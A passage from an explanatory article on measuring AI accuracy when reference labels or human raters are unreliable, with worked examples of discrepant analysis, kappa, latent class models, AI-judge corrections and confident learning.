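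The FDA cautions that checking only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. In its example, the new test made 1 mistake among the disagreements and the older method made 8, so the older method appears to make eight times as many mistakes. Adding the 7 errors that both tests made brings the totals to 8 and 15. The difference of 7 mistakes is correct for the 220 people in the example, but it might not hold for a group in which the condition is rarer.

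### Letting models challenge the answers

AI research has used a similar procedure. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 944 claims from long AI-written research reports, to test software that checks such claims. They first asked specialists, all PhD students who had published in the field, to judge claims from reports on their own research questions. The team hid claims whose answers it already knew among the others, and the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

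The team's remedy is a protocol called audit-then-score. A challenger model judges every claim and, where its verdict differs from the benchmark's, submits its evidence and reasoning. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another AI system, compares this with the reasoning on file and decides which is stronger. The team updates the benchmark before scoring the challenger. After three rounds with human auditors and increasingly strong models, the benchmark's answers were right for 90.9% of the hidden claims.

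This is discrepant analysis with the addition of hidden claims, which show whether an answer is right even when the model and the benchmark agree. The chlamydia evaluators had no way of knowing this. The hidden claims also make the bias measurable. The table converts Huang and colleagues' percentages for the first audit into numbers of hidden claims.

| Expert's first answer | Model's verdict | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
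|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. Before the audit, it matched the experts on 80 claims, or 56%, which was far too low as an estimate of its accuracy. After the audit, it matched them on 116, or 81%, which was too high. The audited score is 12 claims too high because it counts as correct the 16 errors that the model and the experts shared and the 4 claims on which an expert gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, but counts as wrong the 8 claims on which the model was right and the expert didn't switch to its answer.

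The audit corrected none of the 16 shared errors. Later rounds can correct them, because a different model may dispute an answer that the first one accepted, but only if the new models make different mistakes. All three challengers ran on OpenAI models (two on GPT-4.1 and one on GPT-5), so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

The 90.9% is also a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. The team made 120 of the 143 hidden claims by inserting errors into real sentences. A checker that called every claim unsupported would score 84% on the hidden claims, but only 27% on the remaining claims in the test set.

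The team's own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, was the challenger in the second and third rounds, so it helped revise the answers it was later scored against. Running on GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate on the final benchmark. GPT-Researcher, the best rival system at 69.1%, was never used to challenge answers. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, so its lead is probably real, but its true margin may be smaller than 14 points.

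Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on other teams' benchmarks, where they had no hidden claims. After they re-examined only the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Many of the original labels may well be wrong or ambiguous, but the higher figures, like the FDA's 99.5%, count every agreement as correct. In the first audit, the model repeated 16 of the experts' 56 errors, or 29%. If DeepFact-Eval repeated the SciFact labels' errors at the same rate, its accuracy there would be about 91%.

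The strongest argument for audit-then-score is that experts were wrong on 39% of the hidden claims when working alone and on 20% after seeing the model's evidence. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers is good practice when reviewers are reliable, but here it would have kept the worse labels. The model that proposes corrections doesn't need to be scored against the corrected labels, though. A different model, preferably from another company, could take the test.

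The team could also check some agreements with little extra work. When it replayed the audits using a random 75% of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy on the hidden claims was 89.5%, only 1.4 points lower than with all of them. The three rounds involved 790 expert checks on the test set, so skipping a quarter of them would free nearly 200 for undisputed claims. Huang and colleagues already plan for experts to re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, and that re-audit could easily include a random sample of undisputed claims.

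In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed problems from two physics benchmarks, along with their reference solutions, without using a model's disagreement to choose which to check. They outlined their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. They then repaired faulty problems, excluded those they couldn't repair, and supplied a verified answer for the rest. Only one expert reviewed each problem, so some errors probably remain, but this way of choosing what to check doesn't hide the errors that a model shares with the benchmark.

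## Classroom teaching scores, where the expert judges are unreliable too

Retesting and adjudication both need a judge who is usually right, and some questions have no such judge. Trained observers score school lessons against written rubrics, but two observers often score the same lesson differently. When an AI system disagrees with one of them, either could be wrong.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines how to evaluate AI when the expert judges are unreliable. It compares expert ratings of classroom teaching with ratings by two kinds of language model. GPT models, which generate text, scored lessons when prompted, while encoder models, which turn text into numbers, learned to predict the experts' scores. The lessons came from a study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade maths teachers in four US school districts. According to *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), which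 used the same data, 63 specialists in maths teaching scored the videos with one rubric and 19 raters used another. The raters had to be certified and kept recalibrating their scoring. Even so, Hardy found that their reliability, meaning how closely a second rater would reproduce the first one's scores, was very low.

On the standard measures, the encoder models looked "super-human" on every rating task, but that standard is easier to beat when the raters are unreliable. If two experts are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they agree on only 58% of lessons. A model that is right 80% of the time agrees with either expert on 62%, so it exceeds the human level of agreement because it is more accurate. But a model that is right only 70% of the time can also exceed 58% if it has learned the experts' shared habits.

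Hardy's closer analysis found that part of the encoders' success came from spurious correlations, and that both the models and the human raters showed racial bias. He estimated that showing human raters the GPT models' labels would make their ratings worse. On some tasks, though, encoders could cut the cost of human rating by 80% and reduce bias.

### What agreement measures

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can look high when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), people checked chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors, section by section. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time. But each annotator marked an error in only about 10% of sections, so two people marking sections at random at that rate would agree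 0.10² + 0.90², or 82%, of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is about 0.15, which is very low. (The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for different numbers of raters, and gets the same figure.)

A low kappa doesn't always mean the raters are poor. Two independent raters with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate have a kappa of 0.81 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.25 when 2% are.

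### Agreeing and being wrong together

A high kappa doesn't mean the raters are right, either. Lehner describes the common practice of refining the rating process until kappa is high enough, often about 0.7, and then treating the ratings as the truth. Refining the process can make raters more careful, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unemployment claims are fraudulent, and another 300 come from honest people who never answered the agency's questionnaire. Two reviewers both learned the old rule that failing to respond proves intent to defraud, so they tend to mark those 300 as fraud. Each also slips at random in 5% of cases. They agree on 90.5% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.80, but each is right on only 68%.

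Hardy and Kim had 16 language models score the classroom transcripts and found that the models' ratings tracked one another much more closely than they tracked the experts'. They also checked both the models and the experts against a value-added measure, which estimates how much a teacher's students learned in a year compared with what their earlier results predicted. Models that matched the experts better didn't match this measure better, and some matched it worse. Counting only the lessons on which three models agreed often made the match with student learning even worse.

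Value-added measures are noisy, and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom, so weak matches are expected. But noise alone wouldn't make the models agree with one another. Hardy and Kim suspect the models agree because they were all trained on internet text, which contains almost no real classroom talk. Specialised models may do better. In Hardy's *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025), custom models outperformed the average correlation between human raters, and their combined scores aligned with student learning.

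### Estimating accuracy from two fallible raters

If raters' errors are independent, the pattern of their agreements is enough to work out how accurate each one is, even when none of the true answers are known. The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with two tests and two populations.

Suppose raters A and B each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the teacher corrected a student's mistake, about 1,000 lessons in each of two districts.

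| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 440 | 160 |
| Only A says yes | 140 | 100 |
| Only B says yes | 120 | 160 |
| Both say no | 300 | 580 |

The six unknowns are each rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the prevalence in each district. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that there are also six independent counts, because the fourth count in each column follows from the total. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two prevalences, and let d be a rater's sensitivity minus their false-positive rate.

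1. A says yes to 58% of lessons in District 1 and 26% in District 2. If A is equally accurate in both, the gap comes only from prevalence, so (p₁ − p₂)d_A = 0.32. The same reasoning for B gives (p₁ − p₂)d_B = 0.24.
2. If the two raters' answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.58 × 0.56, or 32.5%, of District 1's lessons. They do so for 44%, because both are responding to the truth. The excess, 0.115, equals p₁(1 − p₁)d_A·d_B. In District 2 the excess is 0.077.
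3. Dividing each excess by 0.32 × 0.24 cancels d_A and d_B. This leaves p₁(1 − p₁) = 1.5(p₁ − p₂)² and p₂(1 − p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)², which are satisfied by p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2.
4. So d_A is 0.32/0.4, or 0.8, and d_B is 0.6. A's false-positive rate is 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 10%, and A's sensitivity is 90%. For B the figures are 20% and 80%.

Prevalences of 0.4 and 0.8 fit the data equally well, with both raters usually wrong, so the evaluator has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

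The method also needs the two populations to have different prevalences, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that it can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar. It assumes that each rater's accuracy is the same in both populations, which is doubtful, since Lewis and Torgerson also stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once you know the true answer, knowing that one rater made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether the other did.

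*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the method on AI classifiers. Two models used different columns of a dataset to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000, and men and women were the two populations. The estimated share of high earners was very close to the truth for both. But on a breast cancer dataset, the true prevalence fell outside the confidence interval in both populations.

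### Three or more raters

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model handles any number of raters and also estimates the correct answer in each case. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose raters A, B and C answer a yes-or-no question about 100 lessons. All three agree on 49. A is the odd one out on 9, B on 9 and C on 33. For simplicity, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. (The full model drops these assumptions.)

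The first guess is the majority answer, which A and B each match in 91 lessons and C in 67. In the 18 lessons where A and B disagree, their votes cancel out because they seem equally accurate, so C's answer has only a 67% chance of being right. Where A and B outvote C, the odds are about 50 to 1 that they are right. Recomputing each rater's accuracy with these probabilities gives 90% for A and B and 61% for C. Further rounds leave A and B at 90% and C at 60%. The majority vote overstated C's accuracy because C's own vote decided the 18 lessons where A and B disagreed.

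### Testing a system that is better than its raters

Lehner, working at the MITRE Corporation, used the same idea to evaluate a system that may be more accurate than any expert available to judge it. His method is simpler because it assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that every wrong answer is equally likely. For raters of accuracy Pc and questions with N possible answers, the earlier formula for agreement becomes

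Pa = Pc² + (1 − Pc)²/(N − 1)

He illustrates it with ten cases, four possible answers and four raters. Pairs of raters agree 33% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.11. Solving the equation gives a rater accuracy of 50%. Bayes' rule then turns each case's ratings into a probability for each answer. When three raters say C and one says D, for example, C has an 86% chance of being right. The method groups cases by how certain the best answer is, counts how often the system gives that answer, and corrects for the chance that the answer is wrong. The system's estimated accuracy is 73%, well above the raters' 50%, though ten cases are only enough to show the arithmetic.

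In simulations with three raters who were each 60% accurate, 200 cases and five possible answers, the estimate was consistently within ten points of the truth. It became almost useless with 50 cases and raters who were 40% accurate. When Lehner made some cases harder than others and some wrong answers more tempting, the method tended to underestimate good systems. None of the simulations had raters follow the same faulty rule. He warns against using the method on forecasts, because experts' predictions don't measure an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

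### What shared errors do to the estimates

All these methods use agreement as evidence of truth, so they count shared errors as accuracy. In the two-district example, A is wrong on 10% of lessons and B on 20%, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2%. If both are instead wrong on 6%, spread evenly across the true yeses and noes, the same four steps give A a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 4%, and B 85% and 15%. A's error rate then appears to be 4% when it is really 10%. This mistake can't be detected from the counts, because six equations in six unknowns can usually be solved exactly whether or not the assumptions hold.

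Adding a third rater doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an evaluator uses the Dawid-Skene model to compare old records that are 70% right, an AI system that learned to copy them perfectly, and an independent human reviewer who is 90% accurate. All three agree in 66% of cases, and the reviewer disagrees with both the records and the AI in the other 34%. The model estimates that the records and the AI are always right and that the reviewer is right 66% of the time.

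Less extreme sharing also causes large errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests under 504 combinations of conditions. Two of the tests tended to detect or miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some cases by about 40. The standard diagnostic plots identified the right pair only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 65% of the time. This is probably because the model attributes the first pair's agreement to accuracy, which makes the agreement between the other two look suspicious.

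Models can include extra terms for shared errors, but estimating each one takes more raters, more populations or outside knowledge. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend including these terms even when it is doubtful that errors are shared, because doing so lost little precision in their simulations. They also found substantial bias when an evaluator treated an imperfect test as perfect.

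It is sometimes reasonable to assume that raters' errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared different ways of reading one genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of shared errors, which is believable when the methods work differently. Independence is much less believable for reviewers who took the same course, or for an AI system and the records it learned from. The best protection is to choose raters who rely on different evidence and to include a few cases whose true answers are known.

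### When the evidence doesn't settle the answer

Sometimes raters disagree because the evidence is ambiguous. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which more or better-trained raters can reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which they generally can't. For example, a photograph of a rash may not show which condition caused it.

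Stutz and colleagues used an AI system that identifies skin conditions from photographs as their case study. Dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each image, and earlier evaluations had merged the rankings and kept the top condition as the reference label. Stutz and colleagues instead calculated how plausible each condition was, given the rankings and an assumed level of trust in the dermatologists. They found that the standard evaluation severely overestimated performance. Scores also shifted by several percentage points with the assumed level of trust, which could change which model looked best.

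The data can't easily show how much to trust the expert judges, so Stutz and colleagues vary the level of trust and report the results. A single accuracy figure would be more satisfying, but it would depend on an unchecked assumption.

### How a reference set changed a detector's score

Evaluators often deal with disagreement by keeping only the cases on which all raters agree. In Cecil and Freedman's medical data, this would leave very few errors. The data include 1,741 sections of chatbot answers in which at least two annotators looked for errors and agreed that there was a claim to check. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 of these sections, and they all saw an error in only six.

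The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors. On the sections where annotators were unanimous, it found five of the six errors, but its precision was 2%, which would make it useless. They then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly ones where annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. With the adjudicated answers added, GPT-5's precision was 90%. Its sensitivity was 71% when medical experts adjudicated and 80% when fact-checkers did.

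The model's output was the same in each comparison. The difference was that the adjudicators confirmed most of the errors it had flagged. Individual annotators had found only about a fifth of the errors in the adjudicated set. If two annotators each miss 80% of errors independently, both miss 64%. Dropping the items they disagree on removes most of the errors that either of them noticed, but the 64% that both missed stay in the unanimous set, labelled as correct.

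The 90% is probably too high. GPT-5 helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw, and they read its comments before giving their final answers, so the review wasn't blind. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again without adjudicating its new findings, both precision and sensitivity fell. The adjudicators also weren't very consistent. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both judged, but they nearly always saw an error, so much of that agreement could be due to chance, and their alpha was only 0.05.

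Nobody adjudicated roughly 900 sections where neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had given a reason to look again. Errors that everyone missed therefore count as correct answers, as with the chlamydia tests. The researchers say this is why their scores aren't unbiased estimates.

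## Using an AI judge to extend a small human audit

Judging 400 files twice, as in the Michigan example, takes 800 readings, plus the work of settling disagreements. Many evaluators reduce that work by having a second AI model, an AI judge, mark the system's answers right or wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which AI judges produce the headline score and people check samples to see how reliable the judges are and whether their behaviour has changed over time.

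The judge also makes mistakes, so its acceptance rate, the share of answers it marks right, usually differs from the system's accuracy. A small human sample can correct for the difference. But some corrections need so many human labels that the evaluator would do better without the judge, and a judge that has seen the old records can make the estimate worse.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers (its sensitivity) and 40% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore accepts 760 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the system appears 84% accurate.

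Write a for the system's accuracy, q for the judge's acceptance rate, s for its sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

q = s·a + f·(1 − a)

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = a·(s − f), and therefore

accuracy = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example this is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that the raw score can be too high or too low. With this judge, a system that is less than about 89% accurate looks better than it is, and a more accurate one looks worse. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% moves the acceptance rate only from 84%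 to 89.5%, so improvements also look smaller than they are.

### When the judge saves no human labels

The evaluator has to estimate s and f from answers that people have checked, and any error in those estimates carries over to the result. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected accuracy. If the judge marks M answers, and people check n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, it is

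[q(1 − q)/M + a²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Running the judge on more cases shrinks only the first term. A small gap between s and f makes all three terms larger, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

The table applies this to a system that is 80% accurate and a judge with 95% sensitivity. It assumes an unlimited number of judge verdicts and 200 human labels, split between right and wrong answers in the best proportion. If people checked 200 random answers without the judge, the 95% margin of error would be 5.5 points.

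| Judge's false-positive rate | s − f | Acceptance rate | Margin of error after correction | Labels needed to match 200 direct checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 78% | 3.8 points | 95 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 80% | 4.7 points | 145 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 84% | 6.9 points | 305 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 88% | 10.8 points | 755 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 92% | about 23 points | 3,600 |

The judge in the example, with its 40% false-positive rate, is worse than no judge. These figures are also optimistic, because people have to check answers to learn which are wrong, and finding enough wrong ones takes extra work.

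Choi and colleagues (October 2026) measured how often real AI judges are good enough. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Both tests have answer keys, so the researchers could hide the answers and reveal a few at a time, as if people had checked them. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 judge-model pairs per test and about 470,000 verdicts in all.

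An AI judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and a direct audit would have needed 1.45 times as many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. The 84% is only 3.5 points higher than a judge would score by accepting every answer, because GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right.

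Even in the six successes, whether the judge saved money depends on what a human label costs. At October 2026 prices, the judge in the best pair saved money if a label cost more than about $0.09, but in the most marginal pair a label had to cost more than $21.55. An expert reading of a fraud file might well cost that much, so a good judge could be worth using there. But these results came from multiple-choice questions, and a judge's error rates on fraud files could be quite different.

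Lee, Zeng and colleagues got a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tried beat human labels alone, though a fairly small judge model did on an easier benchmark.

Choi and colleagues also tested a way to get more accurate estimates from the same number of direct checks. Each model stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers grouped the answers by confidence and sampled each group separately, as with the Michigan files. The models were badly overconfident, by up to 60 points on average on MMMU-Pro, but this didn't bias the estimates because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro was 2.46 points. Dividing the labels equally between the groups raised it to 4.56, because most answers fell into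 a few large groups. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only a little with proportional division and was worse than no grouping with equal division.

### Adding a measured correction

A different correction doesn't need s or f. The evaluator runs the judge on every case, has people check a random sample of the same cases, and measures how far the judge's acceptance rate is from the human one in that sample. The estimate is then

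accuracy = judge's rate on all cases + (human rate − judge's rate) on the checked cases

Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 168 and people accept 160. The correction is −8/200, or −4 points, so the estimated share of all 10,000 answers that people would accept is 84% − 4 points = 80%. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

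For the same judge, with a 40% false-positive rate and 200 human labels, it gives a margin of error of about 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the earlier formula and 5.5 for people alone. Choi and colleagues' count of 6 pairs in 56 therefore depends partly on the correction they used, and more of their judges might have been worth using with this correction.

PPI++ refines this method by adjusting how much weight the judge gets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the estimate as the human rate in the sample plus λ times the difference between the judge's rates on all cases and on the checked ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human sample. The best value falls towards 0 as the judge gets worse. For the judge with the 80% false-positive rate, PPI++ would reduce the margin from 23 points to about 5.4, roughly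 the same as using the human sample alone.

This approach assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of the cases being scored. The formula with s and f doesn't always need this. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it stayed unbiased when the share of right answers differed between the human-checked set and the scored set, provided the judge's error rates were the same in both. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system therefore relies on those rates being the same across systems.

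Fiedler gives an example in which correcting two models with one shared set of judge error rates made the comparison less accurate. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (s − f was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with human labels for each model, got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

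A judge's error rates vary from system to system partly because it tends to accept the wrong answers it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. As judges, models overrated systems less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A panel of judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one specialised judging model got 92 verdicts wrong on a health benchmark. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 55.8% of those cases, compared with 27.5% if their mistakes had been independent.

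### When the human labels are wrong too

Both corrections treat the human labels as true. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (July 2026) study the common case where two ordinary coders label a sample and an expert adjudicates only part of it. They extend design-based supervised learning, a 2023 method that estimates a label for every record and corrects the estimates using records chosen at random for human checking.

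Suppose one record in ten goes to the coders, and one in four of those goes on to the expert. A single record that reaches the expert is scored like this:

1. A statistical model predicts, from the automated label and other facts on file, a 0.3 chance that the true answer is yes.
2. The coders both say yes, and a second model that includes their answers raises the prediction to 0.7. The difference of 0.4, divided by the 1/10 chance of reaching the coders, adds 4.
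3. The expert says yes, which counts as 1. The difference of 0.3, divided by the 1/40 chance of reaching the expert, adds 12.

The record's value of 16.3 is not meaningful on its own. A record that never reached the coders keeps its prediction, such as 0.3. The average of these values over all the records is an unbiased estimate of the share of true yeses, even if the predictions are poor and the coders are biased, because each checked record also represents the unchecked ones like it.

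Chew and Williams tried this on 50,000 simulated records, estimating how strongly the true label depended on another variable, where the correct value was 1. The automated labels, a single coder's labels and the older method with the two coders' majority vote all gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and their 95% confidence intervals excluded the correct value in all 1,000 runs. Majority voting failed because both coders tended to err on the same hard items. The new method's intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time. Compared with using the expert's labels alone, it also cut the typical error by 17% and 10% in the two easier scenarios, but gave almost no reduction in the hardest one, where the coders were unreliable.

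The advantage was smaller for a plain share, which is closer to an accuracy score. In the middle scenario, the majority vote's typical error was about the same as the new method's because the coders' mistakes largely cancelled out. But the majority vote's confidence intervals contained the truth only 57% of the time, so they gave a false sense of precision. On 116,000 real Wikipedia comments, some containing personal attacks, the new method cut the typical error by about 15%. The "truth" there came from another panel of crowdworkers, so this result shows only that the method recovers what such a panel would say.

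The evaluator must choose the sampling probabilities and record them. Every kind of case needs some chance of reaching the expert, including cases where the coders agree, for the same reason that agreements between chlamydia tests needed checking. If a manager sends the expert whichever files look odd, there is no known probability to divide by, and no later calculation can correct the estimate.

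The expert must also be right. When Chew and Williams made the simulated expert err in 5% of cases, more often for some kinds of record than others, the estimate was 0.13 too low and the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time.

### When the judge has seen the old records

An AI judge often marks answers against a reference answer. If that reference comes from a faulty record, the judge will probably repeat the error in its marking. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with plausible wrong ones, and GPT-5 marked according to the wrong reference 98% to 100% of the time. The researchers counted this as a good result because they wanted judges to follow the reference. Older judges followed wrong references less often, mainly when the reference was absurd. For example, GPT-4o followed randomly swapped answers to science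 questions only about half the time. But few errors in a payroll file are absurd, and a model's general training won't include the date a particular employee's acting job began.

A judge trained on faulty labels can pick up their errors without seeing any reference. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a model to find names in text using labels from a language model, and about 79% of the names the trained model missed were ones the language model had also missed. A high score on held-back cases is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained two judges to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, and they matched the labels on held-back cases almost perfectly. When the researchers let the task continue for longer, which left the faulty step where it was, the judges'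 accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 records are wrong. A new system repeats 2,400 of those errors and makes 400 other mistakes, so it is 72% accurate and agrees with the records 90% of the time. The judge sees the records and accepts 95% of the answers that match them and 10% of those that don't.

The judge accepts 8,650 answers, or 86.5%. If the evaluator tested the judge on a clean set where every reference answer was right, and found s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the corrected accuracy is (0.865 − 0.10)/0.85, or 90%. This equals the agreement rate, which the evaluator could have calculated without a judge.

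On these 10,000 cases, the judge accepts 2,320 of the 2,800 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 83%. It accepts 88% of the right answers (its sensitivity), because it also rejects most of the answers that correct a record. Those rates give the right accuracy of 72%, but they differ by only 5 points, which is far too little for a usable estimate. Prediction-powered inference on 200 random cases would also be right on average, but its margin of error would be 7.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the 200 human labels alone.

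The evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's false-positive rate on cases where the system repeats an error in the records. In this example, a random sample of 200 cases would include about 48 such errors, and the judge would accept about 46 of them. If repeated errors were rarer, reviewers would need to draw extra files from the groups where faults are likely. Reporting the judge's false-positive rate separately for wrong answers that match the record (95% here) and wrong answers that don't (10%) would expose the problem.

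It is better to give the judge the source documents instead of the records. The examples in its prompt also need to be chosen carefully. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found, for one pair of models, that the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt could raise a system's score but not lower it. Errors matter even more if developers use the judge's score to tune the system. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a loading fault that reversed a label. The judge then marked a correct answer wrong, and automatic tuning deleted the correct tax rules from the system's instructions.

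The people who check the judge can also share its errors. Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator can correct for human mistakes if the error rates are known and the mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the judge and the pay advisors both take their dates from Phoenix, their mistakes aren't independent, and the correction will leave the shared ones in the score.

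## The RVL-CDIP document collection and the limits of automatic error detection

Every method so far needs people to find the true answer in at least some cases. Software that could pick out the wrong records by itself would save most of that work. The best-known automatic method, confident learning, has found thousands of wrong labels in popular test sets. In October 2026 two researchers compared it with a full human review of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Confident learning missed more than three-quarters of the wrong labels on the collection's test pages.

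### How confident learning works

The method needs only the existing labels and a model trained on them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and run it on the fourth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw that item's label. This is cross-validation.
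2. Record the probability that the model gives each class for each item.
3. Set a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the items labelled with it.
4. Count an item as probably mislabelled if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, leave the item out of the count.
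5. Scale the counts up to the full number of items with each label, which gives an estimated error rate.
6. Rank the items by the probability of their own label minus the highest probability of any other, and review the lowest first.

Suppose there are eight pages, four labelled "letter" and four labelled "memo".

| Page | Label on file | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Counted as |
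|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | Letter |
| 2 | Letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | Letter |
| 3 | Letter | 0.80 | 0.20 | Letter |
| 4 | Letter | 0.20 | 0.80 | Memo |
| 5 | Memo | 0.10 | 0.90 | Memo |
| 6 | Memo | 0.30 | 0.70 | Memo |
| 7 | Memo | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 8 | Memo | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |

The threshold for letters is the average of 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, which is 0.70. The threshold for memos is 0.65. Page 4 reaches the memo threshold, so the method flags it. The model also gives page 8 a higher probability of being a letter (0.60) than a memo, but 0.60 is below 0.70, so the method doesn't flag it. The thresholds allow for a model that is generally overconfident about one class. The method estimates one error in eight pages and ranks page 4 first (0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60) and page 8 second (−0.20).

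This works if errors depend only on an item's true class, so that every memo has the same chance of being labelled a letter, whatever it looks like. The model then learns what a memo looks like from the correctly labelled ones, and the mislabelled ones stand out. Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under this assumption and a few others, the method finds every error, even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off. It also did better than seven other methods on photographs whose labels they had changed at random according to class, which meant the errors fitted the assumption.

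### Errors in ten well-known test sets

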